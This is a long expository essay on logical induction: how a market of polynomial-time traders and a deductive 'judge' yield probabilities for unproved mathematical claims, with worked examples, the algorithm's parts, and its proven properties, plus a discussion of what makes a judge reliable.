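# Markets of traders as a basis for an AI's beliefs, and what makes a judge of beliefs reliable

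## Beliefs as prices, and the judge who settles the bets

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to statements, especially mathematical ones that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for improving those probabilities over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices and call the prices good if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits against them. The idea belongs to an older tradition in the philosophy of probability of testing a person's beliefs by asking what bets they ought to accept.

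Every bet needs someone or something to settle it. A proof can settle a bet about mathematics, but it is much less clear what could settle one about ethics. An AI system that reasons about ethics still needs a source for its probabilities.

### Two ways of not knowing

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of its output for two different reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and they have never calculated that digit.

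Not knowing how the coin fell is empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how the world is. Only observation can remove it. Not knowing the digit of pi is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. The definition of pi fixes the digit, so someone who has the definition needs no further information and could remove the uncertainty by thinking more.

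Most practical cases mix the two. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will survive a storm does not know how hard the wind will blow, and also does not know what a given wind would do to the bridge until someone runs the equations. But fairly pure cases of logical uncertainty exist outside textbooks. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) recounts one. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Everybody already had the distances, which determined whether a shorter trip existed, so answering the question took only computation. By June researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer, they proved that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest possible.

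### Bayes' rule, and why it presupposes every theorem

For empirical uncertainty there is a standard account of learning. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H before a piece of evidence E comes in. The probabilities a reasoner starts from, before any evidence arrives, are the prior. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H in the light of E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is its overall probability. Suppose a bag holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and somebody draws one without looking, tosses it and gets heads. The prior probability that it is the two-headed coin is 1/2. That coin always gives heads, and the overall chance of heads was 3/4, so the new probability is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. Another head from the same coin would raise it to 4/5.

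The rule does not supply the prior. If the bag had held 99 fair coins and one two-headed coin, the same first head would have raised the probability from 1% to only about 2%. Evidence never changes a prior of exactly 0 or 1. People have long disagreed about where priors should come from. One famous answer is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method in which simpler hypotheses start with higher probabilities.

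Bayes' rule rests on the ordinary laws of probability, and one of these laws causes a problem in mathematics because it requires every theorem to have probability 1. If A implies B, then P(A) cannot exceed P(B), because B holds whenever A holds. For example, heavy rain cannot be more probable than rain. Now let A be "1+1=2" and let B be any theorem. A theorem holds in every case, so A implies B in the logician's sense. P(B) must therefore be at least as high as P(A), which is 1.

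Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A perfect Bayesian must be as sure of this claim as of 1+1=2 if it is true, and must give it probability 0 if it is false, because its negation is then a theorem. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, but the laws of probability don't allow that answer.

Philosophers call the assumption behind this "logical omniscience", and the statistician I. J. Good noticed the difficulty in 1950. The assumption does little harm when the reasoning is short and the real uncertainty is about coins, but when all the uncertainty is logical, it leaves the reasoner nothing to learn. One natural repair is to enforce the law about implication only once somebody has proved that A implies B, and Ian Hacking and Paul Christiano have both proposed versions of this. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the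 repair does not determine what the probabilities should be before the proof arrives, which is the period that matters. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, they felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Zhang's theorem is soft evidence for that conjecture, meaning that it moves the probability without taking it to 0 or 1, but the repaired laws do not determine how far the probability should move.

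### Shares, prices and Dutch books

Betting gives another way to test probabilities. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the sentence's probability. A reasoner who thinks rain tomorrow is 30% likely posts a price of 30 cents and must buy or sell at that price with anyone who wants to trade. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% will buy, because she expects a 30-cent share to pay 40 cents on average.

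A trader who thinks the chance of rain is below 30% can bet against it by selling short, which means selling a share she does not own. She receives 30 cents now and owes $1 if it rains, for a net loss of 70 cents. If it stays dry, she keeps the 30 cents. Her gains and losses are the same as if she had paid 70 cents for a share in "it will not rain".

In real markets, prices are a less reliable guide to beliefs, partly because traders run short of money and dislike risk. Thicke (2017), in *Market epistemology*, argues that markets can literally hold beliefs and that prices indicate them, but concedes that the belief is often difficult to infer from the price. Logical induction avoids this problem by defining the posted price as the reasoner's probability.

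A reasoner that sets prices carelessly can lose money. Suppose it posts 60 cents for rain and 60 cents for no rain. A trader sells one share of each short, collects $1.20, and owes exactly $1 whether or not it rains. The reasoner has accepted a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Prices that break the law about implication also expose it to a Dutch book. If A implies B, and A costs 50 cents while B costs 40, a trader can short A, buy B and pocket the 10-cent difference. If A is true, B is true as well, and the dollar she collects on B covers the dollar she owes on A. If A is false, she owes nothing and may still collect on B. Frank Ramsey, in an essay written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in a 1937 paper, used arguments of this kind to support the laws of probability.

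The argument sets too strict a standard for mathematics. Anyone who has calculated the digit of pi can make a Dutch book against a price of 10 cents by buying if the digit is a 7 and selling short if it is not. The profit is guaranteed because the digit cannot change. Someone can therefore fail the test just by not having done the arithmetic, as well as by setting careless prices on rain. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the test so that, very roughly, the prices need only withstand traders whose strategies a computer can generate in polynomial time.

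### What a share in P ≠ NP is worth

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or the cube. The most famous open problem in the theory of computation, P versus NP, is defined in these terms, and it is a good example of an unproved logical fact that people can hold beliefs about. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" comes with a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are the same, so that whatever is easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is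 easy, but nobody knows a method for finding such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

P versus NP was still open when Fortnow was writing on 3 December 2026, though two other conjectures had been proved that autumn. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI, completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Garrabrant and colleagues had used in 2016 as an example of a conjecture with a good deal of evidence and no proof. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials, but that result does not settle P versus NP.

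Experts drew different lessons from it. Xataka's *La IA ha encontrado nuevas pistas para uno de los grandes problemas* reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson has said he is 96% confident that P ≠ NP, so a share would be worth 96 cents to him. After the November proofs, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Fortnow also believes P ≠ NP, but he expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine" and says the advances in AI have not changed his mind. He points out that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers. A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he thinks nobody has a good approach to that.

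The two men would hardly trade shares of "P ≠ NP", since they agree about it. They would trade shares of "somebody will prove P ≠ NP by 2040", which is partly a claim about the world because it depends on how people and machines spend their time. In terms of Bayes' rule, they disagree about P(E | H), that is, about how much more one should have expected the November proofs if a proof of P ≠ NP is near than if it is far off. It is hard to see what calculation would make them agree.

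Bill Gasarch, who shares Fortnow's blog, has described how a proof settled another such question while he was still forming an opinion. In October OpenAI found a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Gasarch expected that either someone would beat this figure or, if nobody did for perhaps 35 days, he would lean toward thinking it was optimal. He had not considered that anyone might prove it optimal, but OpenAI then proved that no arithmetic circuit can do better.

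### What makes a judge reliable

Shares have no value until something, called the judge, determines what they pay. In logical induction, the judge is a deductive process, a growing list of sentences that count as proved.

Traders profit by predicting the judge's verdicts, so predicting the truth is profitable only to the extent that the verdicts match it. If a town settles its bets on rain with a gauge under a roof, people who understand weather will lose money to people who know about the roof. The price of a bet on rain will fall towards zero even if the town is wet, and nobody could detect the fault from the prices alone.

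Thicke evaluates the beliefs of markets by reliabilism, the doctrine that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. This seems the right standard for judges too. But to apply it, we have to count the judge's mistakes, so we need another way of finding out the truth in at least a sample of cases.

A digit of pi is easy to check independently of the market. Two people can run different programs on different machines and compare the results, and trading cannot change the digit. Long proofs are harder to check, though the record here is good. Experts disagreed for years about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, recalls that Moshkovitz, his wife, never doubted it while many of her colleagues did. In October 2026 OpenAI published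 a proof together with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This settled the dispute in the believers' favour, although almost no human understood the argument at that point. The doubters won a different dispute that month. Ryan Williams of MIT had long been sceptical of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that some problems can be solved only by something close to trying every possible answer. When AI models disproved it, he said in an interview published as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated. Both questions had distinguished people on each side, so a judge who relied on reputation could not have settled either.

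Even in mathematics, somebody has to choose the judge. Several mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that checks proofs, have confirmed Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication in a refereed journal and then two years in which mathematicians come to accept the result. A share in the hypothesis would pay at once if the existing confirmations settled the bet, but only years later if the Clay Institute's rules did.

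A rain gauge can settle a bet on tomorrow's rain if the place, the hours and how many millimetres count are agreed in advance. The gauge can fail, but comparing it with the neighbours' gauges will reveal the fault. Because there is a verdict every day, we can soon check whether rain fell on about 30% of the days when the price was 30 cents. Rain and the digit of pi are both checkable questions, which means that somebody can later confirm the answer by proof, measurement or outcome.

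No instrument can measure whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dead friend in order to help a stranger, and people who disagree about it share no axioms from which to derive the answer. A panel of philosophers, the public, or the traders themselves after long reflection could vote on it. Any of these votes would give the shares a value, and traders would learn to predict the verdicts. But we would still not know whether the verdicts were correct, because nobody has the correct answers to check them against, and a second panel set up to check the first would need checking too. Philosophers even disagree about whether the question has a true answer.

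Some people hold that a market of traders removes the need for a prior, while others reply that choosing the traders and their starting money amounts to choosing a prior. Some treat the judge as one more trader, with no special standing. Sceptics object that there is nothing for intuitions about philosophical questions to be right or wrong about, so no market could sort the good ones from the bad. Others think bets can be settled properly even when nobody can check the answer. Some would rely on a judge for such questions only after it has earned trust on questions with known answers.

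## How logical induction turns a market of traders into beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues first define when prices count as good beliefs, then give an algorithm that produces such prices. Their criterion requires precise definitions of the market, the judge, the trader and unlimited profit.

### Prices and verdicts

"Logical Induction" defines a market as an endless sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1, and a computer program must be able to produce the lists. The language might be that of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express the twin prime conjecture and claims such as "this program prints 0 when given the input 7". The paper's algorithm gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero on any one day, so a reasoner could in principle write down the whole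 list.

We can picture the reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. One row might hold the claim that a long sum of ones is even. Until the reasoner has counted the ones, 50% is a sensible probability to enter, and it can put a better number in a later column.

A program must also generate the deductive process, the judge's growing list of accepted sentences. By day n the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. One can also think of the list as a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The definition does not require the accepted sentences to be true or to follow from sensible axioms.

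Most verdicts arrive late, and some never arrive, so the definition needs a way to value shares in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues use the term "world" for any assignment of true or false to all the sentences. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence accepted so far true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". This check is deliberately shallow. Let A be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd". No plausible world makes both A and "not A" true, but a world that makes both A and B true stays plausible until the deductive process outputs something that rules it out, such as "A and B are not both true". A computer can do this check on any finite set of sentences with a truth table, whereas no program can decide in general whether a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction.

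### Traders and their orders

Each day a trader issues a trading strategy, a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day's into an order. The order specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy, with negative numbers for sales. For example, buying three shares of one sentence at 40 cents each and selling two shares of another at 30 cents each costs 60 cents net. The trader's account records the cash paid or received along with the shares, so every trade is worth exactly zero at the prices of the day it is made. The trader can profit only later, when prices move or the deductive process rules out some worlds.

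The formulas may use past and present prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a restricted form of division that never divides by zero. These are enough for many useful strategies. For example, a trader can compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, "it is not the case that it is not the case that...". If the plain sentence is 5 cents cheaper, the trader buys 0.05 shares of it and sells 0.05 shares of the double negation. Both shares pay the same in every plausible world, so the trader keeps a quarter of a cent whether the sentence is true or false.

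The criterion concerns only polynomial-time traders, meaning those whose number of steps to write out the formula for day n is bounded by a polynomial in n. A trader with a limit of n² steps has 100 steps on day 10 and a million on day 1,000, so it can do more research before trading as the days pass, but after the first few days it can't finish a calculation that needs 2^n steps on day n. The choice of polynomial time is partly a matter of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit would give a weaker reasoner that runs faster.

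### What it takes to exploit a market

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process only accepts the sentence on day 100. On day 99 the trader holds 99 shares, which cost $49.50. The sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, and in those the trader has lost $49.50. On day 100 these worlds stop being plausible. The trader now holds 100 shares that cost $50 and are worth $100, so it is $50 ahead in every remaining world, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. The trader never risks more than $49.50, and its winnings grow without limit.

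The general definition works the same way. A trader has a plausible net worth for each day and each world plausible on that day, which is what its cash and shares would be worth together in that world. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these net worths, across all days, is bounded below but not above.

Because of the lower bound, gambling alone does not count as exploiting the market. A trader who pays 50 cents every day for a share in an undecidable sentence, one that the axioms neither prove nor refute, could be very rich in some plausible worlds, but its possible losses grow just as fast. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a subtler case in which a trader buys 10 shares and resells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. This trader does not exploit the market either. Every batch makes money, but each puts more at risk than the last, so no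 fixed sum covers the trader's possible losses.

A trader can also exploit a market even if the judge never accepts any of the sentences it buys. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, spending $5. Once the deductive process accepts "A or B", at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit. A judge can therefore correct the prices of a group of sentences without ruling on any one of them.

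The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market relative to the given deductive process. A market that meets it is a logical inductor over that process. The criterion permits any finite loss, so a trader may win a million dollars from a logical inductor as long as its total winnings stay below some finite limit.

The judge may be mistaken, but it must not contradict itself. If it accepted both a sentence and its negation, no plausible worlds would remain, so there would be no further net worths to count. No trader could then exploit any market, so any prices would meet the criterion.

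The idea that a Dutch book should count against a reasoner only if someone could feasibly find it is much older than this definition. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, pointed out that the usual theory requires a person betting on a remote digit of pi to compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of their method, credit Hacking and Ellery Eells with calling for a weaker test. They made the test precise and showed that a computable reasoner can pass it.

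### A sentence about its own price

Trading formulas must also be continuous, meaning a very small change in prices can cause only a very small change in the order. Without this rule, no market could meet the criterion.

A market can contain sentences about itself. A program computes the prices, and arithmetic can describe what programs do, so the language includes claims about future prices. A technique of Kurt Gödel's even lets a sentence refer to itself. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true if the market prices it below 50 cents, in which case a share pays $1. Otherwise it is false and a share pays nothing. A trader who buys one share when the price is below 50 cents, and sells one otherwise, makes at least 50 cents whatever the price.

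That strategy isn't allowed because it jumps from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, and trading strategies must be continuous. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and shift steadily from one to the other in between. At a price of 50 cents it orders nothing, so it makes no money even though the sentence is false. Any continuous order that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must pass through zero somewhere in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the rule as a limit on how precisely traders can read prices, which prevents them from reacting to arbitrarily small differences.

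The rule leads to reasonable beliefs about such sentences. With a new sentence of this kind every day, a logical inductor's prices for them approach 50 cents, or 80 cents if the sentences mention 80 cents instead. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to being asked by a friend with a precise brain scanner about the claim "at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this claim a probability below 80%". Giving the claim a probability of 80% or more at that time makes it false, and giving it a lower probability makes it true. A person who understands this will end up so close to 80% that they cannot tell which side the scanner will find.

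The statistician Philip Dawid had earlier raised a similar puzzle about ordinary forecasting. He imagined an event that happens exactly when its forecast probability is below 50%, which seems to make good forecasting impossible. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer answered in *Defensive Forecasting* that the forecasts can settle towards 50%, where an observer who measures them with only finite precision cannot detect the fault.

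### One price worked by hand

Take a single sentence with price p in dollars, and two traders. The first orders 3(0.9 − p) shares, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above. The second orders 0.3 − p shares, so it changes from buying to selling at 30 cents. Together they order

3(0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 3 − 4p

shares. This is zero when p = 0.75. At 75 cents the first trader buys 0.45 shares for 33.75 cents, and the second sells 0.45 shares for the same amount. The shares will pay 45 cents if the sentence is true.

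| Verdict | First trader | Second trader | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | gains 11.25 cents | loses 11.25 cents | 0 |
| False | loses 33.75 cents | gains 33.75 cents | 0 |

The reasoner running the market neither gains nor loses, whether the sentence proves true or false. At a price of 50 cents, the two traders would have bought one share between them, and the reasoner would have lost 50 cents if the sentence proved true.

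The price of 75 cents is an average of 90 and 30 in which the first trader counts three times as much as the second. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, found the same kind of average in markets where traders are weighted by their wealth. Kelly bettors stake the fraction of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If one holds three quarters of the money and believes 90%, and the other holds a quarter and believes 30%, the price is again 75 cents. After a verdict, money moves between them exactly as Bayes' rule would move probability between two hypotheses. The first trader's share rises from 75% to 90% if the sentence is true, and falls to 30% if it is false. If both traders hold the same opinions about the next question, its price will open at 84 cents in the first case and 48 cents in the second. Garrabrant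 and colleagues describe their results as extending this idea from particular events to every sentence of a formal language.

The logical induction algorithm must handle several complications that the example omits. An order for one sentence can depend on the prices of other sentences and on the whole history of prices, so the algorithm must find all of a day's prices together. Because it can post only fractions, it usually finds an approximate solution. New traders also join every day. In the example, the two traders have unlimited credit and keep their influence of three to one however badly they do, but the algorithm cannot allow either.

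### MarketMaker

The first of the algorithm's three parts, MarketMaker, generalises the hand calculation. On day n, it takes one trader's formula and all earlier prices, and finds prices at which the resulting trade gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting them. Each sentence's new price is its old price plus the number of its shares that the trader orders at the old prices, cut off at 0 and 1. The possible price lists for a finite set of sentences form a cube with one dimension for each sentence. The rule maps each point in the cube to a point in the cube, and it does so continuously because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that any such rule leaves at least one point unchanged.

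At that fixed point the trader cannot gain. If it is still buying shares of a sentence, their price must already be $1, because otherwise the rule would have raised it, and a share pays at most $1. If it is still selling, the price must be zero, so it receives nothing for the shares. Otherwise it orders nothing.

The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to find it. In the worked example, the rule turns p into p + 3 − 4p, which leaves only 0.75 unchanged. If we start at 50 cents and apply the rule repeatedly, the price jumps to $1, then to zero, and keeps alternating between the two. MarketMaker therefore uses brute force. It goes through all the possible lists of fractional prices until it reaches one at which the trade gains no more than 2^(−n) dollars in any world on day n. Because orders are continuous, lists close enough to the fixed point always qualify,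 so the search ends. On day 1 the limit is 50 cents, and a price of 50 cents would pass in the worked example. By day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, and the price has to be within about a tenth of a cent of 75 cents.

The allowances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than $1, so a trader whose formulas MarketMaker receives in advance can never be more than $1 ahead, whatever the truth turns out to be.

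For a single event, this is the main theorem of Vovk and colleagues. A forecaster faces a sceptic whose bets vary continuously with the forecast. The forecaster announces a probability at which the sceptic bets nothing. If there is none, the forecaster announces 1 if the sceptic would buy at every price and 0 if the sceptic would sell at every price. The sceptic's capital then never grows, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. *Predictions as statements and decisions* relates the method to an earlier lemma of Levin's and credits Akimichi Takemura with a first version in 2004. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends it to many quantities at once.

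Vovk and colleagues also show that a forecaster can defeat a weak sceptic with useless forecasts. If the sceptic tests only whether the forecasts are too low on average, the forecaster can pass by announcing 100% every day. If the sceptic also tests whether they are too high on average, the forecaster can still pass by announcing only 0% and 100%. The forecasts became sensible once the sceptic combined many tests, each applied to forecasts near a particular value. On 1,000 random bits, they were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a 1 from the proportion of 1s so far. The quality of a market's prices likewise depends on the variety of traders they must withstand, and Garrabrant and colleagues include every polynomial-time trader.

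### Budgeter and TradingFirm

MarketMaker can handle only one trader, so the algorithm has to merge all the traders into one. Adding up their orders would not work. If one trader gained $1 a day and another lost $2, the merged trader would lose $1 a day, and MarketMaker could keep it from profiting while the first trader made money forever.

Budgeter prevents this by limiting a trader's losses to a budget of b dollars. Each day it calculates how much money the trader would have left in each plausible world, and if necessary it shrinks the day's order until the trader can afford the loss in all of them. Suppose the budget is $1 and the trader spends 50 cents on one share on day 1. On day 2 it orders three more shares at 50 cents each. It could lose $1.50 on these but has only 50 cents left, so Budgeter cuts the order to one share. From day 3 on, Budgeter blocks all of the trader's orders under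 this budget, because without the cut the trader would already have been down $2 in some plausible world.

Budgeter is also the only part of the algorithm that uses the judge's verdicts. MarketMaker limits its losses in every world, whether or not a verdict has ruled that world out. A verdict affects prices by ruling out worlds, which changes how much each trader could lose and therefore how much it may bet.

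A fixed budget can stop a trader who is right. The trader who bought "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents risked $49.50 before the proof arrived on day 100. With a budget of $49, it would have stopped buying for good after day 98. Its 98 shares would still have paid off, but its profit would have been finite. With a budget of $50, it would never have reached the limit. Since no single budget suits every trader, the algorithm runs each trader with every whole-dollar budget.

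TradingFirm, the third part, adds the traders' orders together. It works from a numbered list of all polynomial-time traders, which Garrabrant and colleagues build by pairing every computer program with every polynomial time limit. Each day the firm runs a program for as many steps as its limit allows, and if the program produces no valid formula in that time, its order is zero. Trader number k joins on day k, so only n traders are active on day n.

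The firm multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). For example, trader 1 has a weight of 1/4 with a budget of $1 and 1/8 with $2, and trader 2 has a weight of 1/8 with $1. The weights add up to 1, and some people regard them as a prior. Although there are infinitely many budgets, the first n traders can have lost only a limited amount by day n. Budgets above that amount all have the same effect, so the firm can handle them together.

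Each trader in logical induction keeps the same weight throughout. Its winnings add to its budget, so it can place larger orders if its own formula specifies them. In the market of Beygelzimer and colleagues, by contrast, the Kelly rule makes a winning trader bet more, which increases its influence over the price.

### The daily recursion and the proof

On day n, TradingFirm combines the budgeted orders of the first n traders into a single formula. MarketMaker then searches for prices at which the combined trade gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. These prices are the reasoner's beliefs for day n, and they join the price history that both parts use on day n + 1. MarketMaker has the advantage because it receives the formula before it posts any prices, while the traders can respond to those prices only in ways already written into the formula.

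The proof that no polynomial-time trader exploits these prices is by contradiction. Suppose one does, and let k be its number on the list.

The firm ignores trader k's trades before day k, but this changes the trader's net worth by at most a fixed amount, so the trader still exploits the market. There is also a limit to how much it could ever lose. If the budget b is above that limit, Budgeter never interferes, so trader k with budget b exploits the market too.

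Now consider everything else in the firm. A trader with a budget of b dollars can lose at most b dollars, and the firm counts that loss with its small weight. Added over all traders and budgets, the weighted losses come to at most

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + ...) = 1 × 2 = 2

dollars. In every plausible world, therefore,

firm's net worth ≥ 2^(−k−b) × (net worth of trader k with budget b) − 2.

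If trader k's plausible net worth has a floor but no ceiling, so does the firm's, because multiplying by a fixed positive number and subtracting 2 cannot create a ceiling. The firm would then exploit the market. But MarketMaker always keeps the firm's gains below $1, so no such trader can exist.

The same inequality limits what any trader can win. Because the firm never gains $1, the winnings of trader k with budget b must always stay below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This limit can be very large. Suppose the trader who buys "1+1=2" from day 1 is first on the list. It needs a budget of $50, so its winnings are capped at about $7 quadrillion, which would take about 37 trillion years to earn at 50 cents a day. Suppose instead that the first trader on the list starts buying only on day 100, when the proof arrives. It never risks a loss, so a budget of $1 is enough and the cap is $12. The market then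 cannot keep the price at 50 cents for even 24 days after the proof. How soon after the proof the price must correct depends on how much a trader must risk to profit from the error, and on how early that trader comes in the list.

The programmer chooses the order of the list, so the algorithm has no definite running time, but it would be hopelessly slow in any order. The number of worlds to check doubles with every sentence in the day's orders, so 20 sentences give more than a million worlds, and MarketMaker may have to repeat the check for an astronomical number of price lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call the method impractical and add in their 2017 paper that the way it updates its beliefs is not very transparent. They use it to prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. The other properties they prove follow from the criterion alone, so they hold for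 every market that meets it, whatever algorithm computes the prices.

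## What logical inductors are proved to learn, and where the proofs stop

Most of the theorems about logical inductors are proved in the same way. If the prices kept some fault forever, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the market by betting against the fault. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the fault must fade. Garrabrant and colleagues prove many properties this way, assuming a judge that eventually accepts everything that follows from a consistent set of axioms, and nothing else. For brevity, the descriptions below use traders that switch abruptly between buying and selling, but the full proofs need traders that change their orders gradually.

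### Prices that settle

The price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60. It would earn 20 cents a round and never risk more than 40, because it never holds more than one share. The trader doesn't need to know whether the sentence is true, so prices settle even for undecidable sentences.

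Some reasonable-looking methods lack this property. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* examines reasoners who update their probabilities whenever they see a proof. A proof that A implies B rules out A being true and B false, which tends to lower the probability of A. For example, the axiom of choice implies the Banach-Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them as two balls of the original size. Learning this may make someone doubt the axiom. A person who chooses which theorems the reasoner sees can therefore push a sentence's probability down as far as they like by proving that it implies many others, or up by proving that many others imply it. A logical inductor's prices settle regardless of the order in which the judge's verdicts arrive.

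The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. The prices of theorems approach $1, and those of refutable sentences approach zero. If A and B cannot both be true, the price of "A or B" approaches the sum of their prices. Suppose A and B stayed at 30 cents each while "A or B" stayed at 70. Once the judge had ruled out the worlds where A and B are both true, a trader could make 10 cents every day by selling "A or B" and buying A and B, because the payouts cancel in every remaining world.

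This result, called coherence in the limit, justifies reading the prices as probabilities, but it doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. A reasoner could price every sentence at $0, raise the price to $1 when a proof arrives, and end up right about every theorem without having anticipated any of them.

### Getting ahead of the proofs

Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general, and each run takes far longer than the one before. For any particular input n, the sentence "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is a theorem, since running the program proves it. These sentences can be written down quickly but take a long time to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the judge will not accept that sentence for another million years. They call this provability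 induction, and it holds for any list of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write out.

If the price of the day's sentence kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents of profit and only then buy another. The first proof might take a day, the next ten days and the one after that a hundred. The trader would earn more and more slowly, but its winnings would still grow without limit. Exploitation doesn't depend on how fast a trader profits, so the theorem holds however slow the proofs are, but it also doesn't give a date by which the prices must improve.

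Garrabrant and colleagues compare the list of sentences to the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for stating brilliant results without proof. They compare the market to his colleague G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify those claims. After checking enough of them, Hardy comes to trust new claims whose proofs are far beyond his reach.

The analogy holds only if all of Ramanujan's claims are provable, because the theorem requires every sentence on the list to be provable. If one claim in twenty were false and no efficient method could pick out the false ones, the price would approach 95 cents instead, by the theorem on unpredictable sequences described below. "Provable" here means provable from the judge's axioms, so if those axioms had false consequences, the market would learn to anticipate them in the same way.

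The market also learns how sentences constrain one another. Even when it can't predict whether the program will print 0, 1 or 2 on today's input, the prices of the three possibilities come to add up to $1. If they kept adding up to $1.06, a trader could make a Dutch book by selling one share of each.

### Unpredictable digits and calibration

Some sequences contain no pattern that an efficient trader could find. Garrabrant and colleagues build an example from digits of pi, choosing the positions with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The third position is 61, and the fourth is a number too long for anyone to write out. For each position, the sequence includes the sentence that the digit there is a 7. Nobody can calculate the digits in time to bet on them.

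The price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. If it kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy whenever it did. About one share in ten would pay $1, so the trader would gain 2 cents a share on average. To limit its risk, the trader would never hold more than one share's worth of unsettled claims. The theorem assumes that 7s make up a tenth of these digits of pi, and also a tenth of any endless selection of them that a trader could make efficiently using the market's prices. If a quick method of predicting the digits existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to follow its predictions.

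A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the things it calls 80% likely turn out to be true. Suppose a market priced an endless series of sentences at about 80 cents and 90% of them were true. A trader who kept buying them, and waited for earlier bets to settle before risking more, would gain about 10 cents a share on average. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor cannot keep mispricing sentences in this way forever, provided the proportion of true sentences approaches a limit.

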